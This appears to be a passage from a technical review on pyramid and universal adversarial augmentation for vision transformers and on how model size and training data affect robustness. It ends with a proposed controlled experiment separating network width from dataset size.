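Pyramid Adversarial Training, which Herrmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains transformers on adversarial noise at several scales:

$$\delta = \sum_{s} m_s\, C_B(\delta_s)$$

In each $\delta_s$, all pixels in a tile of $s$ by $s$ pixels share one value. $C_B$ limits that value to a small range, and $m_s$ multiplies it. The usual settings are tiles 32, 16 and 1 pixels wide, with multipliers of 20, 10 and 1 and a limit of 6/255. A 32-pixel tile can therefore shift by up to 120/255, almost half the brightness range, while a 1-pixel tile can shift by at most 6/255. Large blocks of colour hide little of an object's outline, so the label stays correct.

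Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, learned one such pattern for the whole dataset instead of a new one for each image. Because the pattern doesn't depend on the picture, this is closer to corruption-style augmentation than most adversarial methods are. They trained a small transformer, ViT-S/16, for 300 epochs, with two recipes for the ordinary images:

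| Training on ImageNet | Flips and crops (%) | RandAugment and MixUp added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.90 | 79.85 |
| Pyramid, best of five attack lengths | 74.80 | 80.19 |
| Universal pyramid, without a radius schedule | 74.57 | 80.28 |

The universal pattern raised clean accuracy by 1.67 points with the weak recipe but only 0.43 with the strong one, where other augmentations had already reduced overfitting. A large gain from altered images may therefore mainly mean that the baseline lacked regularization.

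The gain also depended on the loss on clean images. Without it, accuracy was 1.76 points below ordinary training. Without the pyramid structure, the universal noise lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 0.21 points at the strengths with reported results.

These results also complicate the flat-minimum explanation, because both patterns raised accuracy even though the universal one left the sharpness of the minimum about the same and the per-image one made it sharper. Chiang and colleagues showed that a transformer can gain from heavily altered images on full ImageNet, but they tested only one network size, so their results don't show how that gain changes with scale.

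### Large pretrained models

Models trained on hundreds of millions of images are also larger than the models discussed above, so the effects of model size and data are hard to separate. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images, including versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. It measured the attack success rate, the percentage of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after an alteration such as a geometric mask or an ImageNet-C corruption.

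Ten times more data went with a success rate 3.2 points lower. But larger models usually train on larger datasets, and in this sample the correlation between the two was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they obtained

$$\mathrm{ASR} = -0.46\,\log_{10}(x_{\text{data}}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(x_{\text{model}}) + 137.67$$

Ten times more data now accounts for less than half a point, and ten times more parameters for 12.5 points. Most of the apparent benefit of data came from model size or from something that varies with it, since the models also differ in architecture and training method.

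These figures describe the robustness of models with different training recipes. They don't measure the effect of an augmentation on clean images, so they don't show that a large pretrained model can train on noise without losing clean accuracy. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for three epochs with geometric masks on half of the images. It then classified clean pictures from ten easy ImageNet classes almost perfectly. The other models did too, so the test is too easy to reveal a loss of one or two points.

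### Separating size from everything else

Most comparisons between small and large networks change other things too. The main ones are:

- **Resolution.** EfficientNets take larger images as they grow, from 224 pixels a side for B0 to 600 for B7. Shrinking a 600-pixel image to 224 averages out independent noise and reduces its standard deviation by a factor of about 2.7, so $\sigma = 0.4$ at 600 pixels hides about as much as $\sigma = 0.15$ at 224.
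- **Training length.** A large network may fit altered images in 90 epochs when a small one needs 180, and a fixed number of steps gives a larger dataset fewer epochs.
- **Normalization.** ResNets use batch statistics and transformers usually don't, so a comparison between them mixes the effect of size with any harm from shared statistics.
- **Pretraining.** A network that starts from clean-trained weights, like Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50, already has the features that clean images need.

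A better-controlled experiment would use one architecture and vary only its width, for example by factors of one, two and four, at a fixed resolution and from random weights. Each network would train on a tenth, a third and all of ImageNet, once on clean images only and once with Gaussian noise of fixed strength added to half of the images. The training length would be chosen on validation images for each combination, so that neither the clean-trained nor the noise-trained network stops too early. If capacity matters most, the drop in clean accuracy from training with noise should shrink with width at every dataset size. If augmentation mainly substitutes for data, the drop should grow with the number of images at every width.

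Three widths, three dataset sizes and two kinds of training make 18 combinations. With three runs of each and a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.2 points, a change in clean-accuracy cost between two widths would have a standard error of about 0.23 points. The experiment could detect a change of half a point, but not the differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points between some of the networks above. Repeating it with stylized images would show whether size also helps when the alteration removes texture from the whole picture.
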